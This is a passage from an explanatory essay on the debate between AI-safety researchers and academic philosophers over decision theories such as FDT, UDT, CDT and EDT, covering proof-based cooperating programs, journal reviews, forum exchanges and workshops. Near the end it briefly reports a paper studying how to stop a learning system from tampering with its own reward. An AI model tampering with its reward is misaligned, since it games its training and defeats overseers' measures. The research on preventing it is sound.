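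PrudentBot makes the second check using the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't recognise FairBot as a suitable partner, because it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects unless Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove this too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to rule this out.

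| Program | Against an exact copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch dropped that assumption in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His FairBot looks only at proofs up to a length k. When k is very small, it finds nothing and defects. Critch proved that two copies cooperate with each other once k is large enough, although one might expect each to search in vain up to the limit and then defect.

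Others have since taken up the result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine-learning paper, rederives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, proposes games between programs as a natural model of how AI agents might interact if they could read each other's code. However, the proofs require programs simple enough to reason about line by line, which large language models are not.

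The theorem is as rigorous as anything in academic decision theory, but it doesn't show that CDT is wrong. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. Someone choosing a program to send against FairBot gets 2 if she sends another FairBot and 1 if she sends DefectBot. No program can get 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Sending FairBot *causes* the other program to cooperate, so CDT recommends it over DefectBot. The two sides disagree about what an agent should do when she can no longer influence what the other program has read, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice. In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore studied players who exchange their programs, and he still rejected cooperation as irrational.

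### In what sense UDT is optimal

The formal case for UDT begins with one agent who has a fixed list of policies and a known prior. As before, M(f, E) is the prior probability that the world runs in the way E if she follows policy f, and U(E) is the utility of that. UDT selects the policy f\* with the highest expected utility. Then, for every policy g on the list:

Σ M(f\*, E) × U(E) ≥ Σ M(g, E) × U(E)

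The proof takes one line, because f\* has the highest total by definition and g is one of the policies that UDT compared, but the result is still useful. The acts a CDT or EDT agent chooses at each point together form a policy. If payoffs depend only on which policy an agent follows, and not on how she arrived at it, her average payoff under the prior can't be higher than UDT's.

Each condition matters. If the prior is wrong, UDT can lose money. Suppose an agent facing counterfactual mugging believes the coin is fair, but it really lands heads 99.5% of the time. Her policy of paying looks as if it is worth $4,950. It actually yields

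0.995 × (−$100) + 0.005 × $10,000 = −$49.50

on average, while refusing yields nothing. Even with a correct prior, the inequality compares averages from before the agent has observed anything, so a causal decision theorist can accept it and still refuse to pay.

The statement also assumes that M can be filled in for policies the agent won't follow. Her program will follow f\*, so "her program follows g" is another mathematical falsehood. Dai's subroutine for mathematical intuition was meant to supply these probabilities. Logical induction gives a principled way to assign probabilities to unproved claims, but it doesn't determine what would have happened under a policy that the agent can prove she won't follow. The inequality therefore assumes the counterpossibles that FDT's critics want explained.

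With a second player, there may be no best policy. Suppose two players each demand a share of $10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than $10. Demanding $9 is best against someone who will settle for $1, but it leaves both with nothing if the other player also demands $9. If each player adjusts her policy to her prediction of the other's, neither can treat the other as part of a world with fixed probabilities.

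Barasz and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they looked for the best program in their class. They found several obstacles to any meaningful standard of optimality, which resembled earlier impossibility results by the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning. For example, one opponent might cooperate only with programs it can prove cooperate with CooperateBot, and another only with programs it can prove defect against CooperateBot. FairBot gets the first to cooperate and PrudentBot gets the second to, but no program can get both to cooperate.

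### Who supplies the acts, states and counterfactuals?

AI-safety researchers can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out how much the academic theories take as given. In Newcomb's problem, the person telling the story lists two acts and two possible states of box B, and adds that the choice doesn't affect the prediction. CDT turns this description into a verdict, but it doesn't explain how a machine would produce the description from its sensor readings, its memory and perhaps its own code. Joyce's theorem doesn't explain this either, because it leaves open which suppositions are correct. This is why Soares and Fallenstein say that the standard theories don't describe an idealised procedure. One of their own two attempts uses graphs, but someone has to supply the graph. The other searches for proofs, and it can go wrong when it proves that a program will never produce some output.

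Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison to defend leaving the "true" operator undefined. They say CDT requires an agent to have a graph of causes, so FDT may require a graph that also includes logical relations. But they concede that the cases aren't equal. Pearl has explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. The comparison is therefore a fair reply to a philosopher who claims that CDT is a complete account of how to decide, but it doesn't excuse FDT's gap, because someone applying CDT knows how to look for the information she lacks.

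Some of FDT's vagueness was deliberate, because its proponents had not agreed on which counterfactuals to use and meant the name to cover several theories. That is reasonable for a research programme, but a philosopher assessing a theory needs to know what it recommends.

### Attempts to meet both standards

Academic philosophers don't insist that a theory close every gap before they publish it. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's version of FDT, which also relies on subjunctive dependence. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek notes that both papers on FDT, by their own account, lack a full or satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. He treats this as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive verdicts and addresses it directly. The separation is useful because a good theory of counterpossibles would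 let philosophers work out exactly what FDT recommends, but they might dislike the recommendations just as much.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines the rival theories EDT and CDT in one language, that of structural equations. These are a standard tool for inferring causes from data, and they express each variable as a function of its causes and of chance. He also proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, which tells an agent to maximise her own model of her counterfactual utility. He measures a theory's performance by how well a population would do if an intervention, perhaps education, made everyone in it follow that theory. He proves that, under certain assumptions, personal decision theory is optimal by this measure.

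His paper defines its terms, as philosophers want, and gives the performance guarantee AI-safety researchers look for. But his measure varies the theory people follow, as Greene's second experiment does, so two-boxers can accept his result and still deny that it shows which acts are rational. Exact definitions make it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but each side still has to defend its choice of measure.

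Other recent work starts from the agent and tries to prove what it will learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that belongs to the universes it considers. To evaluate an act, the agent discards every universe in which it wouldn't perform that act and looks at the rewards in those that remain. This is close to EDT with the whole calculation written out. The paper proves that the agent's beliefs become indistinguishable from the truth if its prior gives some probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself. AIXI can't meet that condition because it never considers a universe that contains itself. Even when the condition is met, the agent's policy may still not be optimal, because an agent can correctly predict the results of its own policy while remaining wrong about policies it never tries.

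*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a known prior. Its agent keeps a set of possible environments for each policy, works out how the policy would do in the worst of them, and picks the policy with the best worst case:

π\* = argmax over π of the lowest expected reward in Ψ(π)

Here Ψ(π) is the set of environments that the agent thinks it might face if it follows policy π. The set can vary with the policy, as it must in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor is between 60% and 99% accurate. The agent takes one box because one-boxing then yields at least $600,000 on average, while two-boxing might average as little as $11,000. If the set contains a single environment, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value.

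The agent is a working program that handles Newcomb-like cases without an exact prior. But its calculation starts from Ψ, which already specifies how the environment varies with the policy. A causal decision theorist could give the program a Ψ in which the contents of box B are the same for every policy, and it would then take both boxes.

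## Forum posts and journal articles

Levinstein and Soares published their version of FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but a philosophy journal rejected a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reasons for a rejection rarely become public, but Schwarz refereed this paper and posted much of his report online in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

### One paper under review

Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors instead rejected the paper, because Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised it once and it still had serious problems. Schwarz found this understandable. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their account has trouble gaining acceptance within it.

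He treated that question separately from whether FDT is true. He is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers, so he did not consider his disagreement with this one a reason to reject it. By his account, a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, position itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought the manuscript met only the first standard. Most of his complaints were about its impossible suppositions and its treatment of CDT and EDT.

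Schwarz also complained that the manuscript mentioned neither Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* nor Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". These earlier theories closely resemble FDT and are motivated by cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The version that MIRI released in 2017 does name Gauthier, so the complaint applies less to the public text. The omission also matters to the argument, because someone who knows the literature on Gauthier will want to hear what FDT's supporters say about Parfit's bomber and coconut cases, and a referee can insist on an answer.

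Schwarz says the journal rejected the paper mainly because its presentation could have been much clearer and more accurate, not because its authors were outsiders or because it broke "obscure standards of academic philosophy". Highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, but he thought this paper could probably have appeared after a few more rounds of major revisions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum with a doctorate in philosophy was impressed that it had come so close, having never heard of a non-academic getting into a good philosophy journal without an academic co-author.

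Schwarz is a reliable source on his own reasons, but less so on the editors'. Being an outsider can also hurt an author indirectly. Bensinger said the paper was poorly situated in the literature because it was written by AI researchers who knew that literature less well. Levinstein and Soares's success suggests that the idea itself didn't prevent publication. But their paper was more cautious and also had a philosopher as co-author, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

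### What forums catch

Academics sometimes skip the journals too. MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* as a "low-time-commitment" way of getting at the disagreement. He apologised that it was "sloppier than I'd usually aim for in a philosophy paper" and short of references, but he preferred posting it to delaying further. He warned that he would probably have no time for the comments, but he did argue there with Demski about priors and policies. In a journal, that exchange would have taken years, if it had happened at all.

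MacAskill's readers improved his main example, the bomb. One commenter noticed that he hadn't said whether the simulated agent sees it. In 2026 Schmied, citing a comment by Stuart Armstrong, called the original underspecified and rewrote it in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. In his version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The Right box, which cost $100 in the original, now holds a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. This gives FDT's critics a better counterexample than MacAskill's, although Schmied himself thinks LessWrong is closer to the truth than they are.

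Schwarz's blog has worked in a similar way, with readers catching things that a referee might miss. After they pressed him on the point, he added a note to his post that the blackmailer can make mistakes. Another reader told him about "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw", a 1991 paper in *Mind* by the philosopher John Leslie. In Leslie's example, if you have a perfect clone and you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. His idea is very close to FDT's treatment of copies, but Schwarz's list of neglected predecessors doesn't include the paper.

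Forums also have readers who will check a technical claim within days. In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT by imagining a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. One predictor checks whether you have the gene. Another simulates you and is also right 99.9% of the time, but it errs in exactly the cases where the gene doesn't match your choice, so the two predictors always agree. He claimed that FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first and one box against the second. This seemed absurd to him, since the predictor's method can't matter if both methods always give the same answer.

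Readers on LessWrong replied that FDT recommends taking two boxes against both. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, it does so whatever FDT recommends, and an FDT agent has no influence over it. Taken literally, the example does have this consequence. The LessWrong version of the post no longer contains the argument, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still does. A drawback of easy revision is that two people can read what they think is the same essay and find different arguments in it.

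Another reader took up MacAskill's doubt that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. Suppose I play a prisoner's dilemma against my twin. I sit in a red room and he sits in a blue one. My program is written in C, and his is in an imaginary language, c, which is C with uppercase and lowercase letters swapped.

1. Suppose FDT cooperates in my situation, and consider the full record of the computation that leads to this.
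2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout. The result is still a valid record, so FDT also cooperates when its user is in the blue room and the twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program from C to c never changes what it does, so my twin cooperates.
4. The same steps show that if FDT defects in my situation, my twin defects. Mutual cooperation is better, so I cooperate.

I only have to be able to work out his choice from mine, without deciding whether our two programs are "the same algorithm". I think this is a good answer for twins in mirror-image situations, and more precise than MacAskill's calculator example requires. It is little help with a brother who only thinks somewhat as I do, or with a predictor who uses a rough model of me. Because the answer appears in a comment on a blog post, a philosopher writing about FDT is unlikely to see it.

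### What forums lose

A journal article gives critics a fixed statement of a claim to respond to. The AI-safety side has lacked such statements for much of its history. When Schmied wanted a clear statement of the idea that an agent should do whatever her earlier self would have committed to, the best he could find was in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, written ten years after Dai first posted UDT.

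Supporters also disagree about how much they are claiming. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* has a confident title, but a commenter there understood MIRI to be confident only that the correct theory belongs to a wider family, "LDT" (logical decision theory), and to regard FDT as one formalisation with known flaws. The commenter thought it would probably be "dangerously suboptimal" to tell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do exactly what FDT says, and nicer to tell it what a good decision theory should achieve. Bensinger also explained that "FDT" was an umbrella term all along, so a critic can refute one version and then be told that nobody meant that version.

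Forum writers have little duty to cite, either. Schmied compares his proposal with the work of Fisher, Gauthier, McClennen and several other philosophers, but admits that he hasn't fully read any of the papers. A journal referee would have told him to read them. He singles out Meacham's theory as FDT's closest academic relative, since the two seem to make the same recommendations if one sets aside the choice of counterfactuals. He also admires a footnote in which Meacham discusses something like updatelessness. Meacham's proposal dates from 2010 and Dai's from 2009, so the two communities had closely related ideas almost from the start.

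Readers' votes are a poor substitute for referees, because readers can admire a rebuttal without finding out whether the person it criticises thinks it describes his view correctly. In January 2019, the LessWrong user dxu answered Schwarz in an open thread on the site, arguing that a blackmail victim might be merely hypothetical. Schwarz seems to have learned of the reply only sixteen months later, in May 2020, when a reader of his blog brought it to him. The reader found it "quite confusing" but reported that people on LessWrong thought highly of it. Schwarz thought dxu had misunderstood his post.

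Votes can also limit how often a critic can reply. One critic, who had attacked Yudkowsky's decision theory among other views, complained that LessWrong let him comment only once an hour because his recent posts had negative scores. But on the Effective Altruism Forum, his attack got so many upvotes that Yudkowsky wondered about fake accounts. The attack also covered animal consciousness and the philosophy of mind, so the votes don't show what either forum's readers thought of FDT.

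Tone also affects how people respond to these posts. Yudkowsky declined to answer most of the attack because it opened with personal criticism before making any argument to support it. When Bentham's Bulldog posted his own piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called its "insulting tone" inappropriate, and another found it funny but thought he was wrong. Bentham's Bulldog offered to change any phrases that people objected to. A post's score doesn't show whether readers voted against its jokes or its argument. LessWrong's readers also don't always vote down their critics. MacAskill's polite post had a score of about 80 there, and more than fifty comments, about three years after he wrote it.

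### Reasons for staying away from journals

Some of the neglect comes from a low opinion of philosophy as a discipline. A community that thinks most of a field is bad will tend to miss the work in it that supports the community's own views. In 2011 Muehlhauser titled a LessWrong post *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*. He was not telling people to ignore philosophers, though. In another post that year, *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, he pointed out that many standard LessWrong positions had been standard for half a century among followers of W. V. Quine, who wanted philosophy to be continuous with science.

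Shlegeris gave a more measured version in his 2019 question-and-answer session, when someone asked whether any academic decision theorists were excited about MIRI's research, or whether he had a compelling explanation of why the field had failed to see its merits. He answered that philosophers seemed to him "pretty ineffective" at answering the philosophical questions he cared about, citing how well the effective altruism community had done in ethics for its size. He therefore wasn't surprised that academic decision theorists had other priorities. He also suspected a deeper difference of outlook, and explained it with a contrast from Scott Aaronson's writing on quantum mechanics. Some people regard the equations of physics as real and tables and chairs as rough approximations to them, while others regard the tables and chairs as real and the equations as tools. Shlegeris guessed that academic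 decision theorists mostly belong to the second group, and so are less interested in which theory one would write into an agent.

That may describe some philosophers, but Lewis and Joyce used equations readily. And Shlegeris conceded that Schwarz's complaints about missing literature were probably "completely legitimate".

Garfinkel argued, more practically, that AI-safety researchers have no pressing need to engage with academic decision theory if the criteria philosophers argue about mostly recommend building the same machines, as he at first expected. Bensinger wanted more exchange and blamed MIRI for the lack of it. He thought MIRI "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many other priorities to put in the effort he would have liked.

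### How far to defer

This leaves an outsider unsure whom to believe. Shlegeris found it "tricky" to disagree with the most obvious experts. He felt better about it because he thought he understood their criticisms and could see particular mistakes in them, while they seemed not to understand some of the motivations for FDT. Someone who was wrong could feel the same way, and Shlegeris admitted that disagreeing on this basis might not be the right policy.

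Bentham's Bulldog says "literally zero" academic decision theorists accept FDT, and he defends deferring to them with a rule of thumb from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander says that a mainstream consensus is usually wrong when its defenders won't engage with a critique and merely call it problematic, but usually right when they call it incorrect and write papers explaining why. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers' treatment of FDT is closer to the second case.

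But the two replies he recommends, MacAskill's forum post and Schwarz's blog post, are not papers, and MacAskill observed how little academics had said about the subject in public. Greaves couldn't tell whether FDT and its relatives amounted to a rival theory at all, which is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to reject them. So a count of zero supporters doesn't distinguish people who studied FDT and rejected it from people who are waiting for a clearer statement or have never looked at it.

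If no specialist who has studied FDT closely accepts it, how strongly that counts against FDT depends on how many have studied it. Suppose, for illustration, that FDT is good enough for each specialist who studies it closely to have a one in five chance of accepting it, and that specialists decide independently. If three have studied it, the chance that none accepts it is 0.8³, or about 51%, so their unanimity is very weak evidence against it. If twenty have, the chance falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Specialists who trained on the same literature are not independent, which makes their unanimity weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

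A LessWrong commenter disputed the count, objecting that it treated only people who publish exclusively in philosophy journals as experts. He claimed that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies or research organisations outside universities, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. He gave no names or numbers, so his claim is as hard to check as the one he disputed. In both cases, the result depends almost entirely on who counts as an expert.

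I think deferring to philosophers is more reasonable on some of FDT's claims than on others. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone should carry out a plan or act on a disposition once doing so no longer benefits them. Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham made serious cases for views like FDT's, other specialists examined them, and most kept the standard view. An outsider who finds it obvious that the hitchhiker should pay ought to be less sure after learning this. But very few philosophers have written about whether an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of a function that other things also compute, so their failure to endorse FDT on that claim is weak evidence against it, and an outsider has to judge the arguments directly.

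## Workshops, conferences and written exchanges

Some philosophers have discussed these theories in person with the people who proposed them. In May 2015, the two communities met for a week at Newnham College, Cambridge, for a conference called "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence".

### The Cambridge conference

The lead organisers were the Cambridge philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. MIRI (2014) announced the conference as a joint project with the university's philosophy department and its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to Logic List's *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, MIRI also paid for it, and two philosophical charities added money for graduate students.

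An agent who is deciding what to do may have evidence about what she will decide, and that evidence can change the decision. The subject suited both sides because causal decision theorists knew this problem from Death in Damascus and MIRI's researchers knew it from the five-and-ten problem.

The provisional programme on the University of Cambridge's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference* page lists nineteen talks, a tutorial and a public lecture. Joyce spoke on the epistemology of choice. Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to acts she is still choosing between, and Alan Hájek argued that she can in "Deliberation welcomes prediction". Soares's talk, "What is a what if?", was about counterfactuals. His colleague Patrick LaVictoire presented the logic behind FairBot and PrudentBot. Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that FairBot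 cooperates with itself, spoke about making decisions with logical counterfactuals. Afterwards, MIRI (2015) counted at least six talks directly on its research agenda, including the public lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

We can't tell from the programme what people came to believe, but the conference did have a follow-up. That October, Price began a graduate seminar with Yang Liu, who had just come to CSER from Columbia. In an email to the group, Price (2015) hoped they would get far enough to see why the philosophy of decision theory seemed relevant to "friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe and beneficial. Two years later, he and Liu were running a series of workshops on the subject.

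### MIRI's own workshops

MIRI's workshops were smaller and more practical. At each one, about a dozen people spent between a weekend and three weeks on open problems. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the participants and some of the results. A three-week workshop in April 2013 improved on earlier work by LaVictoire and led to Barasz and colleagues' paper on cooperation by proof.

The September 2013 workshop was on the foundations of decision theory. MIRI (2013) announced eleven participants, including Dai, Christiano, Slepnev, Yudkowsky and Kenny Easwaran, who was then at the University of Southern California. They looked for well-posed problems, extended the work on cooperation and made some progress on formalising UDT. Easwaran also developed the idea for a paper there. He presented it in Cambridge in 2015 as a talk on classifying Newcomb-style problems, and the paper later appeared in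 a philosophy journal.

Two other philosophers attended MIRI workshops in 2015. Preston Greene went to one on "logical decision theory" in June, a month after speaking in Cambridge. Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford, attended another in August with Soares and Yudkowsky. Greene later published his chapter on success-first theories, and Levinstein wrote his paper on FDT with Soares. Of the three philosophers' papers, only Easwaran's has a documented origin at a MIRI workshop. The follow-up work that MIRI lists for the two 2015 workshops is about the length of proofs and about fixed points.

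From August 2016 MIRI also ran workshops on machine learning, but other workshops still covered decision theory. In November 2016, for example, participants worked on which decision theories agents end up with when they start from other theories and modify themselves, the question behind Son of CDT.

### Decision theory and the future of AI

Price, Liu and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich held the first workshop in their series at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 28 to 31 July 2017. The abstracts on DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* page show that speakers disagreed about how much the two fields had to offer each other.

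Ramana Kumar, who had attended two MIRI workshops, presented joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo. He distinguished discovering the norms of instrumental reasoning from working out which decision procedures to install in AI systems, in institutions and, if possible, in ourselves. CDT and EDT are the most popular answers to the first question, but he thought they were clearly not good answers to the second. He used the distinction to recruit philosophers, arguing that they could help with the second project and that some of them had perhaps been working on it all along. Two years later, Garfinkel and MacAskill separated criteria of rightness from decision procedures in their exchanges with the AI-safety side.

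R.A. Briggs was more doubtful that the puzzles matter, arguing that real cases in which the theories disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description instead of choosing between decision rules. This is plausible for people but less so for software, because anyone with access to the code can copy it exactly. Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist, went further and examined reasons to think that decision theory might have little relevance to the future of AI.

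David Danks made a point similar to a complaint that MIRI's researchers make about academic theories. He pointed out that both decision theory and AI methods need someone outside the system to specify its goals, its possible actions and the contexts in which its use is appropriate. A more autonomous system would need less of this, but people depend on those specifications to keep the system beneficial. Joseph Halpern, who had also spoken in 2015, discussed the effort that thinking takes. In one of his models, an agent chooses between programs, and longer running times count against a program. He used the model to explain why people give too much weight to the evidence they hear first, which can be sensible for someone who finds thinking difficult.

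The second workshop took place in Munich on 27 and 28 July 2018. The programme from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists a talk by Johannes Treutlein on how the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems differs between humans and machines. Wolfgang Spohn, whom Yudkowsky and Soares name as a predecessor, spoke on equilibria in games. In 2019 the series moved to the Australian National University in Canberra, where Joyce and Danks were among the speakers. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III* describes that meeting as invitation-only. Covid prevented a fourth workshop in Beijing.

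Nobody on the three speaker lists gave MIRI as an affiliation, though three of its staff had spoken in 2015. The series brought decision theorists together with AI researchers, but only some of its sessions concerned the theories MIRI had proposed. A project that Cambridge and Munich ran from 2020 to 2024 kept the series' name. MCMP, Munich's centre for mathematical philosophy, advertised an event in that project about how AI is changing scientific research.

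### Three papers in *Synthese*

The organisers also edited a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Its introduction, *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021), explains that some of the seven papers began as talks in the series and others came from an open call.

In his paper, Easwaran classifies Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that makes acts and states correlate. He classifies decision theories by where in that structure they place a hypothetical intervention. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition can be taken to cause both the prediction and her choice. Someone who imagines changing only the choice holds the prediction fixed and concludes that she should take both boxes, while someone who imagines changing the disposition changes the prediction too and concludes that she should take one. A theory can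 also treat more than one point of intervention as relevant, in which case different notions of rationality can conflict without any of them being simply a mistake. Easwaran was still defending this kind of view in 2026, when he said that CDT is right about acts and FDT about algorithms.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks what decision theory an AI system has if its goal is to get a high score from an overseer. The agent uses a decision theory to choose the act that will earn the best score, and the overseer uses one to calculate that act's expected utility. Oesterheld shows when the agent's theory describes its behaviour and when the overseer's does.

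Newcomb's problem can illustrate why it matters what the overseer sees. Suppose she sees only which boxes the agent takes. If she scores the choice by EDT, one-boxing earns 990,000 points and two-boxing 11,000. The agent's choice causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If she scores by CDT, two-boxing always earns 1,000 points more, so even an EDT agent takes both. Now suppose she looks inside the boxes afterwards and awards a point for each dollar the agent has won. The score then depends on what was in box B, and the agent has to decide for itself whether its choice bears on that. A CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

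So a builder can't always tell how a system will behave in these cases from the system's method of choosing, and may have to look at how the overseer scores it. People can accept this whichever theory of rational choice they prefer, so the two communities can agree on it more easily than on a verdict about Newcomb's problem.

In a paper that grew out of his 2017 talk, Reuben Stern argues that if causes always come before their effects, one can work out whether one thing is causally relevant to another from times and probabilities, without considering what would happen if someone intervened. He thinks this is especially useful to a causal decision theorist who wants to know whether she may use dominance reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction came before her choice, so her choice can't be one of its causes. Stern's argument supplies a step that descriptions of the problem usually take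 for granted, but someone who thinks non-causal connections also matter can accept all of it.

The other papers are further from the dispute. In one of them, Kumar, Victoria Krakovna (who also attended MIRI's workshops) and two co-authors study how to stop a learning system from tampering with its own reward.

### The exchanges of 2019

Carl Shulman's suggestion of a quick way to understand the disagreement shaped MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill chose to criticise the 2017 paper on FDT so that there would be "a clear object of discussion", though he had also read a revised version of Levinstein and Soares's paper. He asked readers to take his critique as a sign of respect for FDT's developers. He credits Demski with suggesting, in reply to one of his objections, that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing against some predictors. Answering this reply made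 MacAskill's objection more precise but did not change his conclusion.

In the question-and-answer thread that November, Shlegeris invited questions about his work and said that his answers would be informal and would represent his own views, not MIRI's. Although decision theory wasn't the intended topic, one reader quoted Greaves's complaint about rigour and asked about the experts' scepticism. Shlegeris replied that he would love to hear whether sceptics of updateless theories really agreed that nobody should build a CDT agent.

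Garfinkel, one of these sceptics, replied that he agreed, and his exchange with Bensinger followed. Garfinkel introduced the labels R_CDT and P_CDT only on his second attempt to explain himself, after Bensinger had responded to a different distinction, between brains and machines. Garfinkel later edited one of his comments to add that MacAskill had stressed the same point.

### From a grid to a cube

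The 2021 conversation was a short online chat among Carlsmith and Beckstead of Open Philanthropy; Demski, Garrabrant and Bensinger of MIRI; and Ben Pace of LessWrong. Carlsmith said afterwards that his interest was mostly personal, as he was writing his essay on controlling the past.

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he began by asking for a case where FDT and an updateless version of EDT give different verdicts. Demski answered that FDT was supposed to be a general framework, while updateless EDT was one specific theory. This puzzled Carlsmith, who had been picturing the theories in a grid:

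| | Counterfactuals | Conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Judge acts by everything the agent knows | CDT | EDT |
| Judge policies by a prior | Updateless CDT, which he took to be FDT | Updateless EDT |

Garrabrant replied with his cube, which has a third axis: whether the agent identifies with a physical object or with an algorithm.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that Carlsmith's grid left out the distinction between counting only the causal effects of one's own body and choosing for both twins. Suppose the twins already exist and neither learns anything more before choosing. Judging by a prior then makes no difference, because the agent has no new information to set aside and her policy is a single act. If she counts only the causal effects of what her own body does, she defects, whether or not she is updateless. FDT recommends cooperating because it treats her as choosing for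 both twins. So updateless CDT, in the sense that Carlsmith's grid suggests, is a different theory from FDT.

The missing axis is easy to overlook because EDT also recommends cooperating if the twins are similar enough. Demski explained that a causal decision theorist can see an EDT agent as mistakenly believing that she controls everything correlated with her. Someone who identifies with her algorithm thinks it is good to treat her copies as under her control, though EDT's reasons for doing so may not be quite right.

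With the third axis, the theories and the competing uses of "FDT" come apart:

| Theory | The agent identifies with | She compares options by | She judges from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | A physical object | Causal counterfactuals | All she now knows |
| EDT | A physical object | Conditional probabilities | All she now knows |
| Timeless decision theory | Her algorithm | Causal-style counterfactuals | All she now knows |
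| UDT, as Dai hopes to develop it | Her algorithm | Conditional probabilities | Her prior |
| FDT, as Bensinger meant it | Her algorithm | Either | Her prior |
| FDT, as Demski used it | Her algorithm | Either | Either |

Carlsmith's opening question had no single answer because updateless EDT, for an agent who identifies with her algorithm, is one version of FDT in both Bensinger's and Demski's senses. One can still ask whether an updateless agent would act differently if she used counterfactuals instead. Garrabrant thought it was hard to construct a case where she would. He offered XOR Blackmail as an easy case for agents who use all their information, since an EDT agent who receives the letter about termites pays and a CDT agent doesn't. But suppose that both judge policies from before the letter, when the chance of termites is q. Their expected losses are:

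Pay if a letter comes: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

Refuse if a letter comes: q × $1,000,000

Even under EDT, the policy doesn't affect q, so both agents refuse. Garrabrant said one has to "cheat" to make the theories differ here, by giving the agent strange beliefs, though he thinks all real agents have such beliefs. He hoped better mathematical models of agents would eventually remove the need to choose between the two theories.

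Demski questioned the axis about updating, which requires a prior. He asked how much information that prior should include, and whether a realistic agent has a prior or only a sequence of partly coherent beliefs. At times he had thought that updatelessness was doomed and that theorists would need another reason to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Beckstead said he had previously thought of the theories in a two-by-two grid too, and that he appreciated the larger one. His question about how many votes come with his own was harder. A reader of the published conversation later proposed a small model. Ten people vote, and there are two equally likely possibilities: either each of them has a 60% chance of voting for candidate A, or each has a 40% chance. If you take your own vote for A as evidence, the first possibility becomes 60% likely. You should then expect this share of the other nine to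 vote for A:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

If you vote for B, the figure is 48%. Voting for A therefore goes with 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 extra votes from other people. To use this evidential count, an FDT agent would need to know how much of the correlation comes from shared reasoning, which the model doesn't include.

### What changed people's claims

The conversation changed how Carlsmith and Beckstead classified the theories, and Bensinger admitted that the 2017 paper had failed to make its scope clear, but nobody announced a new view about which theory is correct. The thread on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar effect on Garfinkel, who kept his criterion of rightness but became less sure that its rivals would recommend building the same machines. In both exchanges, people could find out what the other side meant by a word before defending a position. MacAskill, by contrast, had to choose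 a reading of FDT before he could write, and much of the later discussion was about whether he had chosen the right one.

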